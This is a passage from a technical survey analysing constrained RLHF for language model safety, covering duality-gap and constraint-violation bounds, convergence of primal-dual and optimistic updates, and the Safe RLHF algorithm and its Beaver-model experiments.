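Here the sum of absolute differences runs over complete responses, and both divergences are for the prompt x. The number ν is the parametrization gap. Let M be the largest absolute value that either the reward r(x, y) or the distance from the limit, c(x, y) − τ, takes for any prompt and response. The theorem also needs a stronger form of Slater's condition, in which some network undercuts the limit by more than Mν. Then

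0 ≤ D_θ − P_θ ≤ (M + β + M · λ_ν) · ν,

where λ_ν is the best multiplier for the unrestricted problem with its limit lowered by Mν. With several constraints, the sum of the multipliers takes the place of λ_ν.

The proof works with that stricter problem. Let π_ν be its best policy and P_ν its value.

- A network that imitates π_ν has an expected cost at most Mν higher, which still meets the original limit. Its reward is at most Mν lower and its KL term at most βν worse. So P_θ ≥ P_ν − (M + β)ν.
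- D_θ is at most g_θ(λ_ν), which is at most g(λ_ν). The stricter problem has no duality gap when every policy is allowed, so g(λ_ν) = P_ν + Mνλ_ν.

Subtracting the first bound from the second gives the theorem.

The two-answer example fits this pattern. With only two policies available, the hardest policy to imitate gives each answer with probability 1/2. Its distance from either available policy is 1, so ν = 1. M is also 1, and the theorem requires a network that falls below the limit by more than 1. Always giving B falls below it by exactly 1, so the theorem does not apply and the gap of 0.5 doesn't contradict it. With six evenly spaced probabilities, ν falls to 0.2 and λ_ν is 0.5. The bound is then (1 + 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.3, and the true gap is 0.1.

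### The error in the constraint

A small duality gap still leaves open whether the trained network meets the limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore also bound the difference between the network's expected cost and that of the optimal unrestricted policy, which does meet the limit. Suppose that the developer uses dualization, finding the best multiplier λ* for the unrestricted problem and then training a network with it fixed. If training finds the network with the highest Lagrangian, the two expected costs differ by at most

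√(2 · L · (M + β + M · λ*) · ν),

where L is the largest value of g″, the second derivative of the dual function.

To see where the square root comes from, plot the network's Lagrangian against λ. It is a straight line, and g is a curve that never falls below it. Suppose that at λ* the line lies δ below the curve, and that the two expected costs differ by Δ. The slopes of the line and the curve then also differ by Δ, since each slope is τ minus an expected cost. Moving a distance t along the λ axis in the direction that brings the two together leaves a separation of at most

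δ − Δt + Lt² / 2.

The separation can't be negative, so setting t = Δ / L gives Δ² ≤ 2Lδ. The gap δ is at most (M + β + Mλ*)ν, because a network that imitates the best unrestricted policy loses at most this much, and the network with the highest Lagrangian does at least as well. Zhang and colleagues reach the same inequality through the curvature of the perturbation function.

Some network has an expected cost within Mν of the target, but training selects the network with the highest Lagrangian, which may be a different one. The Lagrangian is flat near its maximum. In the two-answer example with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, a policy that gives A with probability 0.55 has a Lagrangian only 0.005 below the maximum, yet its expected cost is 0.1 over the limit. L is 1 there, so the formula also gives √(2 × 0.005) = 0.1. The square-root dependence on lost value therefore cannot be improved.

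The bound on the objective follows from the bound on the cost. The network's reward minus its KL penalty differs from the optimum by at most (M + β + Mλ*)ν plus λ* times the constraint error.

Zhang and colleagues propose to keep adjusting the multiplier and retraining, which leads to the best multiplier for the networks, λ_θ, in place of λ*. Their constraint bound for this method is

2 · √((L + L² / μ) · (M + β + M · λ_θ) · ν),

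where μ is the second derivative of g at λ*. The extra term appears because λ_θ can itself differ from λ* by an amount of order √ν, and the expected cost changes with the multiplier at a rate of up to L. Since μ is at most L, this bound is at least twice the bound for dualization when the two multipliers are similar. It also assumes in advance that λ_θ lies in a region around λ* where g curves upward by at least μ. In their experiments the iterative method nonetheless followed the thresholds more closely, so the order of the two bounds does not predict which method works better.

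### Illustrative numbers

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0.1 and required the average safety score to rise by between 3 and 9 points. The other quantities in the table below are illustrative. M is 30, which is modest given that the paper's plots of safety scores extend down to −50. The multiplier is 1, and the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt averages 25, a standard deviation of 5 points. L is 250 because g″ is this variance divided by β. The second column spreads ν evenly over a response of 500 tokens.

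| ν | Error per token over 500 tokens | Bound on the duality gap | Bound on the constraint error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 30 | 123 |
| 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.60 | 17.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.060 | 5.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000002 | 0.006 | 1.7 |

At ν = 0.01, the duality gap is at most 0.6 points, which a developer might accept. The constraint bound is 17.3 points, almost twice the largest threshold. A model trained to be 5 points safer than the reference model could be 12 points less safe without contradicting the theorem. The constraint bound in the first row rules nothing out, because two expected costs that both lie within 30 points of the limit can't be more than 60 points apart. To guarantee a constraint error of at most 1 point, ν would have to be about 0.00003.

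The largest shortfall Zhang and colleagues measured was about 2.7 points, with dualization at a threshold of 5. The bound may therefore be far too pessimistic, but if so, confidence in the trained model rests on the measurement rather than the theorem.

### The demands on ν

The per-token errors in the table are so small because errors add up over a response. If the distribution of each next token is off by at most ε in the same norm, the distribution of responses after T tokens is off by at most Tε. An error of 0.001 per token over 500 tokens gives a bound of 0.5. Defining ν on whole responses removes the factor 1 / (1 − γ) from the formula, but ν itself can then grow with response length.

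This growth is not just an artifact of a loose inequality. Suppose the target policy always writes the same 500-token refusal and the network reproduces each token with probability 0.9995. The error per token is 0.001. The network completes the refusal with probability 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or 0.78, so the two response distributions differ by 0.44. (Most of the other 22% might be harmless variations, but the theorem uses the worst case, in which they have the highest possible cost.)

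Ordinary sampling settings can cause larger errors than this. Zhang and colleagues generated responses by sampling only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. That can change a next-token distribution by up to 0.2, so the responses come from a slightly different policy than the one in the theorem.

The assumption also covers every policy on every prompt, and a counting argument shows that no real network satisfies it with a useful ν. The argument counts the policies that pick one of two fixed responses with certainty for each prompt. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 33 trillion three-token prompts, so there are 2 to the power of 33 trillion such policies on those prompts alone. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has at most 2 to the power of 112 billion settings of its weights. Any two different policies in the set differ by 2 on some prompt,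 so no setting can be within a distance below 1 of both. There are far more policies than settings, so some policy is at least 1 away from every setting, and ν is at least 1.

But if ν is at least 1, the stronger Slater's condition requires a network that stays below the limit by more than M, which is by definition the largest distance any response can be from the limit. The two assumptions therefore contradict each other for any model of this size that accepts all three-token prompts, so the theorem, read literally, does not apply to such a model.

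The KL divergence part of the assumption is even harder to satisfy. Consider a policy that always writes one particular random string of 500 tokens, each of which the reference model would choose with probability 1 in 32,000. Its divergence from the reference model is about 5,190. A network that writes the string 99.9% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model differs from this policy by only 0.002 in the first norm, but its divergence is lower by about 5.2.

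Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, rely on the same assumption. They train models to turn questions into database queries, with a reward of 1 if the query returns the right result. The constraints require properties such as correct formatting and executable code in at least 95% of responses. Their bound on the gap has the same form as that of Zhang and colleagues, whom they cite. Because every score is either 0 or 1, M is 1 and the bound is much smaller for a given ν. But no policy can exceed a 95% requirement by more than 5 percentage points, so the stronger Slater's condition can hold only if ν is below 0.05. As written, their assumption also allows a different network for each prompt, which is too weak because a model has to handle all prompts with one set of weights.

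Du and colleagues avoid ν by stating the constrained problem over all policies. They describe Zhang and colleagues' work as mainly a study of the gap due to parametrization, and caution that its guarantees can't be compared directly with their own because the assumptions differ.

### Training to the best network

Both sets of theorems also assume that training solves a very large non-convex problem almost perfectly. Paternain and colleagues assume that, for every multiplier, the reinforcement learning algorithm comes within a fixed amount δ of the highest possible Lagrangian. They justify this by noting that such algorithms perform well in practice. Zhang and colleagues assume in their main theorems that the network attains the maximum exactly.

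In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran one epoch of direct preference optimization (a method that trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses) for each value of the multiplier. Chen and colleagues took a single reinforcement learning step between multiplier updates. Either procedure may end far from the best network for the current multiplier.

An appendix by Zhang and colleagues partly allows for imperfect training. It accounts for the effect of training error on which multiplier the algorithm finds, but the theorem then bounds the cost of the best network at that multiplier, rather than the cost of the network that training produced and the developer deploys.

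The argument with the line and the curve holds for any policy, so it also covers that network. If training stops δ short of the best network's Lagrangian, the term under the square root grows from (M + β + Mλ*)ν to (M + β + Mλ*)ν + δ. With L = 250, a shortfall of 0.1 points allows a constraint error of up to 7.1 points, even if ν is zero.

### A narrower bound near the reference model

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons to expect a small ν: large transformers are universal approximators, and alignment training keeps models close to the reference model. Universal approximation guarantees that some sufficiently large network can approximate a given target to a given accuracy, but not that one network size works for all targets.

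A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. The proofs average over prompts, so they need the error to be small only on average over the training prompts, not on every possible prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained on a dataset of about 30,000 comparisons, and a network with 7 billion weights could plausibly approximate a great many policies on so few prompts. But they used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and learns a small rank-8 correction to some of them, so the relevant ν is the one for policies that such corrections can produce.

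The second reason matters more, because the proofs use the assumption only for Gibbs policies π_λ, the reference model reweighted by exp((r − λc) / β), at a few values of λ. They don't need it for any other policy, including the ones in the counting argument. We can therefore replace ν with the error in imitating these few Gibbs policies, and the proofs still hold.

For these policies there is also an exact expression for the lost value. Completing the maximization over all policies showed that a policy's Lagrangian equals g(λ) minus β times its KL divergence from π_λ. Let κ be the divergence KL(π_θ ‖ π_λ*) of the trained network from the Gibbs policy at the best multiplier, averaged over prompts. Then δ = βκ. Let V be the largest average variance of the cost under Gibbs policies, so that L = V / β. The constraint error is then at most

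√(2 · L · β · κ) = √(2 · V · κ).

This bound does not contain M or β, and it applies to any network that training produces. With V = 25, a divergence of 1 allows an error of up to 7.1 points, and a divergence of 0.02 allows up to 1 point. A response's divergence is the sum of its tokens' divergences, so a divergence of 0.02 over 500 tokens averages 0.00004 per token. By a standard inequality, the probability error per token could then be as large as 0.009, which is over 100,000 times what the general bound allows for the same guarantee.

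It is less clear whether trained models get this close. With β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy can be far from the reference model. Each additional point of net score, r − λc, multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and scores in these experiments vary by tens of points. The target policy therefore concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference model can produce, and training has to find them for every prompt.

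Small imperfections then produce large divergences. Suppose the network and the reference model both produce a certain group of responses 1% of the time, and the net score of these responses is 5 points below β · log Z_λ(x), the score at which reweighting leaves a probability unchanged. The Gibbs policy divides their probability by e⁵⁰, so it almost never produces them. They add 0.5 to κ, which alone permits a constraint error of 5 points when V = 25. To reach a divergence of 0.02, training would have to come within 0.002 points of the highest possible Lagrangian. A larger β would make the target easier to imitate but leave the model less free to improve on the reference model.

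Developers can't easily check κ either. They can estimate the trained model's scores and its divergence from the reference model by sampling, but κ also depends on log Z_λ(x). Estimating this term requires averaging exp((r − λc) / β) over the reference model's responses, and at β = 0.1 a few rare high-scoring responses can account for nearly all of the average. If the sample misses them, the estimate of κ will be too low.

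## Convergence theorems for alternating updates of model and multiplier

The duality theorems compare optimal values. They don't cover training, in which a developer alternates small updates to the model and the multiplier. The second guarantee, that this process converges to a solution, needs a separate proof, because the process can fail to converge even when the duality gap is zero.

### Cycling around the solution

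The two-answer example without a KL penalty has no gap. Its Lagrangian is p − λ(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the harmful answer A, and the solution is p = λ = 1/2. Write x = p − 1/2 and y = λ − 1/2. Then

p − λ(2p − 1) = 1/2 − 2xy.

This function is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x when y is fixed and linear in y when x is fixed. Gradient training moves x uphill and y downhill. With step size η, and with both updates computed from the old values,

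new x = x − 2ηy and new y = y + 2ηx.

Adding the squares of the new values of x and y shows that each update multiplies x² + y² by 1 + 4η². If 2η = 0.1, each variable moves by a tenth of the other, and each update multiplies the distance from the solution by √1.01, or about 1.005. Over 500 updates, the distance grows by a factor of about 12. A run that starts close to the solution, at p = 0.54 and λ = 0.5, reaches p = 0.08 after 473 updates and p = 0.94 after 500.

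The cause is a delay in the multiplier's response. The multiplier keeps rising while the model's cost is above the limit, so it is too high by the time the cost has come down to the limit. The model then overshoots into refusals, and the multiplier falls until it is too low. One full cycle takes about 63 updates here. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, by Yining Li, Peizhong Ju and Ness Shroff, gives the same calculation for bilinear problems with any number of variables.

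Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the pair circles the solution at a constant distance. Updating the two variables in turn, so that the multiplier update uses the new policy instead of the old one, keeps the pair on an ellipse around the solution, so it still doesn't converge.

A KL penalty damps the cycle. Near the solution, it pulls p back toward 1/2, and each update replaces x with x − η(4βx + 2y). In this example, for β up to 1, simultaneous updates from nearby starting points converge exactly when η is below β. With η = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the distance from the solution falls to about 8% of its initial value after 500 updates, whereas with β = 0.01 it grows about sevenfold.

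### Averages, best checkpoints and final models

The average over a run behaves much better than the run itself. Adding up all the updates of y gives

average of x over T updates = (last y − first y) / (2ηT).

If y stays bounded, the average of p therefore approaches 1/2. Setting 2η = 1/√T keeps y bounded, because the distance to the solution then grows by a factor of at most 1.65 over the whole run. The average of x is at most 2.65/√T times the initial distance. After 10,000 updates, that average is less than 3% of the initial distance, but the final pair is 65% farther from the solution than the initial pair was.

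An average-iterate guarantee covers only the mean of the policies that training produces, while a last-iterate guarantee covers the final policy. A best-iterate guarantee falls between the two. It ensures that some policy produced during training is good, but the developer may have to test many checkpoints to find it.

An average-iterate guarantee doesn't imply a best-iterate one when there are two requirements. Suppose a developer trains the model to the exact optimum for each multiplier, again without a KL penalty. An even mix of "always A" and "always refuse" is optimal, but every checkpoint is one or the other, so it has either a cost of 1 or a reward of 0.

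Deploying the average policy would mean storing every checkpoint and drawing one at random. A thousand checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 14 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Averaging the weights instead would give a different policy, because response probabilities aren't linear in the weights. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) also object on safety grounds that the constraint holds only in expectation over the draw, so the policy a user gets may violate it badly.

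Most convergence theorems are nevertheless of the average kind. A recent one for Safe RLHF comes from Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They treat a conversation as a discounted constrained MDP that never ends and estimate updates directly from human judgments, with no reward or cost model. After T iterations, both the average shortfall in reward and the violation of the average policy are at most a constant times

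1/√T + L · √(log M / M) + γ^H / (1 − γ).

The first term is the optimization error. M is the number of people who judge each comparison, L measures how strongly errors in the estimated preference probabilities affect the estimated rewards, and H is the length at which the algorithm cuts off a conversation.

The theorem assumes a table with an entry for every state-action pair, and each iteration needs comparisons for every entry. To make the second term shrink as fast as the first, the number of judgments per comparison, M, must grow like T log T, where T is the number of iterations. For 1,000 iterations, that is about 6,900 judgments per comparison. The experiment used simulated judges on a problem with 10 states and 4 actions, where increasing the number of judges from 64 to 256 made little difference. Liu, Kline and Wei leave neural networks and tests on language models to future work.

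If a theorem allows a violation of at most ε, a developer can offset it by training against a limit that is stricter by ε. In the two-answer example, a margin of 0.05 lowers p from 0.5 to 0.475 and reduces reward by 0.025, which is the margin times the exchange rate λ* = 0.5. This works only if some policy can meet the stricter limit and the developer can put a number on ε, which a bound that holds "up to a constant" doesn't provide. If the original theorem covers an average of checkpoints, the guarantee of zero violation also covers only that average.

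### Training the model fully for each multiplier

Dual descent trains the model to (nearly) the highest Lagrangian for the current multiplier, measures the cost, adjusts the multiplier, and trains again, instead of updating the model and multiplier simultaneously in small steps. Paternain and colleagues analyze this procedure for near-universal networks. They claim convergence to the optimal solution in their introduction but only a "locally optimal, feasible solution" in the next section, and their theorem proves neither claim.

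It shows that after enough rounds the dual function at the current multiplier satisfies

P − network error ≤ g_θ(λ) ≤ P + ηB/2 + δ + ε.

Here η is the multiplier's step size, B bounds the squared size of the constraint terms, and ε is an accuracy the developer picks. As before, P is the optimum over all policies, and δ is the allowed shortfall in training. "Locally" means that the training step may end at a local maximum, but only if its value is within δ of the global maximum.

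The theorem thus guarantees a dual value near the global optimum, but it does not bound the policy's reward or cost. In the two-answer example, the dual value at λ = 0.5 is exactly optimal, but one of the maximizers there is the policy that always gives A and breaks the limit.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, whose monitoring task can't be solved with any fixed weighting of the rewards, concluded that dual methods don't in general converge to an optimal policy. They instead proved a guarantee about the agent's behavior over time. The agent follows the best policy for the current multiplier for a while, updates the multiplier from the rewards it just collected, and repeats this indefinitely. If some policy satisfies the constraints with some slack, the scores are bounded, and the measurements are unbiased, the agent's long-run averages satisfy every constraint with probability one. Its expected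 reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum, where B now bounds the size of a single constraint term.

In the two-answer example, if λ starts at 0.49 with a step size of 0.02, the agent gives A, and the cost of 1 raises λ to 0.51. The agent then refuses, λ drops back to 0.49, and the cycle repeats. Half the answers are A, so the sequence as a whole meets the limit, but a developer who stops at either value of λ gets a policy that always gives A or one that always refuses.

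The multiplier must therefore keep updating after deployment. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do this with state augmentation, which gives the policy the multiplier as an extra input and trains it on many multiplier values. As the multiplier changes at run time, the policy switches among the behaviors it has learned. A chatbot provider could do the same by scoring live responses with the cost model, but how strictly the chatbot treated one user would then depend on what it had recently told others. In principle, constrained RLHF with a KL penalty doesn't need state augmentation, because the penalty leaves a single best policy for each multiplier.

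### Primal-dual DPO

Du and colleagues designed a version of dual descent for language models and proved bounds on both reward and constraint violation. Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO relies on the Gibbs formula, which implies that if a policy is optimal for some reward, the logarithm of its probability relative to the reference model determines that reward up to a constant for each prompt.

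Their algorithm, PD-DPO, first runs ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons and obtains a model π_r. The next step is harder, because nobody has collected comparisons according to r − λc. Du and colleagues solve the Gibbs formula for the cost,

c(x, y) = (r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − β · log Z(x)) / λ,

and substitute it into the Bradley-Terry model for the harmlessness comparisons. The term with Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt, and π_r supplies the difference in reward. The reference model then cancels as well. For each comparison, the loss is

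−log σ((β/λ) · [log(π(safer) / π_r(safer)) − log(π(less safe) / π_r(less safe))]).

This is ordinary DPO on the harmlessness comparisons, with π_r as the reference model and β/λ as the KL weight. A larger multiplier lets the new model move farther from π_r toward safe responses.

After each training round, the algorithm samples N responses from the new model and asks M times whether each one is safe. If annotators call a response unsafe 73% of the time, its estimated cost is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The multiplier then rises or falls in proportion to the average estimate, but stays between 0 and 2ρ. The developer must know ρ, an upper bound on the best multiplier, in advance, though in practice Du and colleagues tune it.

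After K rounds, PD-DPO returns one of its K models, drawn uniformly at random. If the multiplier starts at ρ, and C bounds the size of the cost, the theorem gives

shortfall in the objective ≤ constant × (ρC/√K + B),

expected cost over the limit ≤ constant × (2C/√K + B/ρ).

For C = 10, reducing 2C/√K to 0.1 takes 40,000 rounds, each a complete fine-tuning run. The bound holds on average over the random draw, so the model drawn may have a higher cost.

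B collects the estimation errors. Two of its terms shrink as 1/√N and 1/√M. The others measure how well the comparison data cover the responses that the optimal policy and the trained models give, and these coverage terms make the bound uninformative for language models. Du and colleagues give each prompt-response pair its own coordinate, so evidence about one response carries no information about another. A pair missing from the harmlessness data has a coverage term of 1/√γ, where γ is now a regularization constant, not the discount factor. The theorem multiplies this term by at least √γ · C, where C is the largest cost a response can have, so the product is at least C for any γ. A language model that writes long responses almost never reproduces one from the dataset, so B/ρ is at least about C.

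A second algorithm collects new comparisons as it trains and adds a bonus for responses that the data cover poorly. Its bound has no coverage terms, but the bound becomes small only when the number of rounds is large compared with the number of possible prompt-response pairs. There are about 33 trillion possible three-token prompts alone.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and simpler procedures than the one in the theorem. One version kept the multiplier fixed. Another started from the model trained with λ = 2 and updated the multiplier using scores from an existing cost model instead of human labels. This second version took less than an hour to train. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both versions beat the other methods on reward and cost scores. On the Safe RLHF group's test prompts, the group's own Beaver-v3 did better, though training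 it requires more memory. Du and colleagues leave extending their theorems to parametrized policies for future work.

### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods update with a prediction of the next gradient to counter the delay that causes cycling. The simplest prediction is linear and adds the latest change in the gradient to the current gradient, giving twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the bilinear example with 2η = 0.1, applying this correction to both variables shrinks the distance to about 8% of its initial value in 500 updates, whereas plain updates multiply it by 12.

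Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) brought this idea to constrained MDPs in *ReLOAD* (reinforcement learning with optimistic ascent-descent). In their comparison of last-iterate theorems, Lu and colleagues list the ReLOAD result as covering several constraints, with no stated convergence rate.

Li and colleagues adapt optimism to constrained RLHF. Their algorithm keeps a current policy and multiplier, along with a predicted policy and multiplier. Each round has four steps:

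1. Starting from the current policy, compute a new predicted policy with the previous predicted multiplier.
2. Starting from the current multiplier, compute a new predicted multiplier from the cost of the previous predicted policy.
3. Return to the current policy and update it with the new predicted multiplier.
4. Return to the current multiplier and update it with the cost of the new predicted policy.

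Each policy update maximizes the Lagrangian minus a second KL penalty, which holds the result close to the current policy.

When every policy is allowed and each update is exact, the final policy and multiplier converge together. After t rounds,

KL(π* ‖ π_t) + (λ* − λ_t)² ≤ constant × ρ^(t−1),

where π* and λ* are the solution, the divergence is an average over prompts, and ρ (here a rate) is below 1. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded scores, and a reference model that gives every response at least some fixed positive probability. This is the kind of guarantee a developer wants, since it covers the model that comes out of the last round. It still allows a small violation at any finite t. If every cost lies within 30 points of the limit, a divergence of 0.0001 permits a constraint error of up to 0.42 points.

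To illustrate the theorem, Li and colleagues use a problem with two responses. The first earns a reward of 1, but its probability must not exceed 30%. That is already its probability under the reference model, so the reference model is the solution. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, the optimistic method converges and plain primal-dual updates diverge. Much of this difference comes from the step size. Linearizing the simultaneous plain updates around the solution shows that they converge from nearby starting points for any common step size below about 0.24. Plain updates also converge with a step size of 0.6 if the multiplier update uses the new policy instead of the old one. Optimism allows larger steps here, but plain updates with a KL penalty can also reach the solution.

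For networks, the algorithm replaces the exact policy updates with natural gradient steps, which are scaled by how much they change the response distribution. Li and colleagues show that the last iterate then approaches a neighborhood of the optimum at the same geometric rate. The size of the neighborhood depends on an approximation error, which they define as the distance between the parameters after the actual step and after an exact natural gradient step. They write that large enough batches can make this error as small as desired.

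The approximation error cannot be the whole error for a network. It is zero when the gradients are exact, so the result would then put the limit at a saddle point, a pair in which the policy is best for the multiplier and the multiplier is best for the policy. But a saddle point exists only if the duality gap is zero, and the gap can be positive when the set of policies is restricted. As the paper notes, the natural gradient steps match the exact policy updates when every response has its own parameter. For other networks, the neighborhood must also depend on what the network can't represent, which the definition of the error leaves out.

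The large experiment also departs from the theorem. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the Safe RLHF group's reward and cost models, updating the policy with PPO and applying the linear prediction only to the multiplier. In the bilinear example, simultaneous updates with this one-sided correction nearly stop the outward spiral, but the distance from the solution still grows by 2 or 3% in 500 updates, so any convergence must come from the KL penalty or other damping. They also chose large steps, including one of 0.5 for the logarithm of the multiplier, to make the plain method unstable. For scores of up to 30 points, the theorem's example settings would give a multiplier step of about 0.01. The optimistic run ended within the safety constraint with a competitive reward, while the plain run ended less safe. The comparison supports optimism at large step sizes but doesn't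 show whether it helps a developer who chooses smaller ones.

### Last-iterate theorems with regularization

Lu and colleagues get a last-iterate guarantee differently, by adding damping to both variables. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for randomness, gives each multiplier value a unique best policy. A small quadratic penalty pulls the multiplier toward zero and makes the dual function curve upward everywhere. Both terms bias the solution slightly, and in the theorem they shrink with the target error ε.

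Between multiplier updates, the algorithm can train the policy almost fully or take a single step. Single steps work because a small change in the multiplier moves the best policy only slightly, so a policy that starts close to the best one can stay close to it. The number of policy-gradient evaluations needed for an error of ε grows as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Policy training between multiplier updates | Growth | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.01 |
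|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete | 1/ε² | 100 | 10 thousand |
| One step, after training the first policy accurately | 1/ε^3.5 | 3,200 | 10 million |
| One step, from any starting policy | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 | 10 billion |

Once the alternating updates have settled on a multiplier, the algorithm goes back to the initial policy and trains it at that fixed multiplier to produce the final policy. Small errors in the policy used during the alternating updates therefore affect the final policy only through the multiplier. In a test with two actions, a standard primal-dual method oscillated, while the single-step version converged to zero violation.

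Many earlier last-iterate theorems assume that a run can start in any state. Token-level text generation violates this assumption because a response always starts from a prompt, never from the middle of a sentence. Lu and colleagues don't need the assumption. Their setting also includes problems with one step per run, so it covers the case where a whole response is treated as a single step. A KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a fixed extra reward of β · log π_ref(y | x).

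The hidden constants are the main obstacle to using these rates for a language model. The single-step analysis bounds the error in the multiplier's gradient by a quantity proportional to the number of actions. If an action is a response of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, that number has more than 2,250 digits. Treating each token as an action reduces it to 32,000, but other factors then grow with the cube of the effective run length, which is about 100 million for 500 steps. Lu and colleagues extend the single-step result to policies whose scores are linear in fixed features, if the features' approximation error is at most of order ε⁴. This extension doesn't cover language models either, because they learn their features during training.

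### The theorems compared

"Tabular" in the table means that the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action.

| Theorem | Policy class | What each update must achieve | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternain and colleagues | Near-universal networks | A Lagrangian within δ of the highest, for every multiplier | The dual value, to a neighborhood of P |
| Calvo-Fullana and colleagues | All policies | The highest Lagrangian, and unbiased measurements of the constraints | Long-run averages, while the multiplier keeps changing |
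| Liu, Kline and Wei | Tabular | Gradient estimates from many human judgments | The average over all iterates |
| Du and colleagues | All Gibbs policies for bounded scores | The exact minimum of the DPO loss, and human safety labels | A policy drawn at random from all rounds |
| Li and colleagues, exact version | All policies | An exact update of the response distribution | The last policy and multiplier |
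| Li and colleagues, network version | Parametrized policies | A nearly exact natural gradient step | The last policy and multiplier, to a neighborhood of the optimum |
| Lu and colleagues | Tabular, or linear in fixed features | A natural gradient step with accurate value estimates | The policy retrained at the last multiplier |

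## What training runs show about the multiplier and the threshold

None of these theorems covers the procedure that Dai and colleagues used. Safe RLHF combines clipped PPO updates of the model with an unusual update of the multiplier, and it keeps the last model without averaging. We can learn how well this works only from training runs.

### The Safe RLHF algorithm

At each step, the model generates two responses to every prompt in a batch, and the reward and cost models score them. The KL penalty applies at every token and is split equally between the reward and the cost.

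The algorithm then estimates two advantages for each token. The reward advantage A_r is how much more reward followed the token than the model usually collects from that point, and the cost advantage A_c is the same quantity for cost. Let ρ be the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The reward loss is

L_R = −E[min(ρ · A_r, clip(ρ) · A_r)],

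where clip(ρ) limits ρ to the range from 0.9 to 1.1. Once a good token has become 10% more likely, the loss gives no reason to raise its probability further. The cost loss L_C has the same form with A_c, and training minimizes

(L_R − λ · L_C) / (1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the direction of the update and stops its size from growing with λ, as *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, explains for an earlier method. Cost then gets half of the weight at λ = 1 and 91% at λ = 10. Each term contains half of the KL penalty, so the penalty's weight after the division is always β/2.

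As printed, the cost term is clipped in the wrong direction. Training should make costly tokens less likely. But because the formula subtracts λL_C, the clip takes effect only when a costly token has become more than 10% more likely, and it then removes the gradient that would lower the token's probability again. It doesn't limit how far an update can lower that probability. A single clipped term using the combined advantage A_r − λA_c would avoid this.

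Training also includes an imitation term with weight γ, which pulls the model toward the example answers in the Alpaca instruction dataset. This term is not divided by 1 + λ.

The multiplier follows the rule

log λ_new = log λ + α · λ · J_C,

where α is a step size and J_C is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The algorithm estimates J_C from a moving average of recent cost scores.

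Updating log λ keeps the multiplier positive, but it also makes the multiplier's rate of change depend on its size. For a constant J_C, each update changes 1/λ by about −αJ_C, so λ changes in proportion to λ². With α = 0.01, a starting value of 1, and a cost that stays 1 point over the limit, the multiplier needs about 90 updates to reach 10 and about 10 more to reach 100. After a few more, it is astronomically large. So if no available policy can meet the limit, λ grows without bound. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the model's updates bounded, but at λ = 100 helpfulness has only 1% of the weight.

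Once the multiplier becomes small, it can take many updates to grow back. With α = 0.04 and a cost 3 points below the limit, λ falls from 1 to about 0.08 in 100 updates. If the cost then rises to 1 point above the limit, λ takes about 300 updates to return to 1.

### Differences from the algorithms in the theorems

Safe RLHF departs from the assumptions of the convergence theorems in several ways. For example, the theorems assume exact or nearly exact policy updates, but Safe RLHF takes clipped steps on small batches.

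- The effective step size of the multiplier changes with λ². The theorems use steps that don't depend on the multiplier's current value.
- The moving average includes the costs of earlier versions of the model, which adds to the delay that causes cycling. In the bilinear example from the previous section, averaging over the last five updates triples the growth rate of the outward spiral.
- The two updates don't follow the same Lagrangian. The cost in the model's loss includes half of the KL penalty, but the cost in the multiplier's rule doesn't.
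- The imitation term isn't part of the constrained problem, so even a run that converged would solve a different problem.
- During training the model samples at temperature 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. When Dai and colleagues plotted the rewards and costs of the finished models, they had the models always choose the most likely token. A model can meet the limit under one of these settings and exceed it under the other.

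### The 2023 experiment

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 example instructions. They ran Safe RLHF three times in a row, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round they collected new comparisons and trained new reward and cost models. They changed the settings by hand.

| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting λ | Multiplier step α | Imitation weight γ |
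|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 8 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 |

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In pairwise comparisons by human judges, Beaver-v3 gained 238 Elo points over Alpaca-7B for harmlessness and 364 for helpfulness. On the usual Elo scale, those gains correspond to winning about 80% and 89% of comparisons. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gains were 268 points for harmlessness and 245 for helpfulness.

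This was a large improvement by the standards of 2023, and it came without a loss of helpfulness. But the fall to 2.45% doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier, because the data, scoring models and settings all changed between rounds, and the researchers added red-team prompts from the second round on. It also doesn't show whether the model met the constraint, which limits the average cost score rather than the share of harmful responses.

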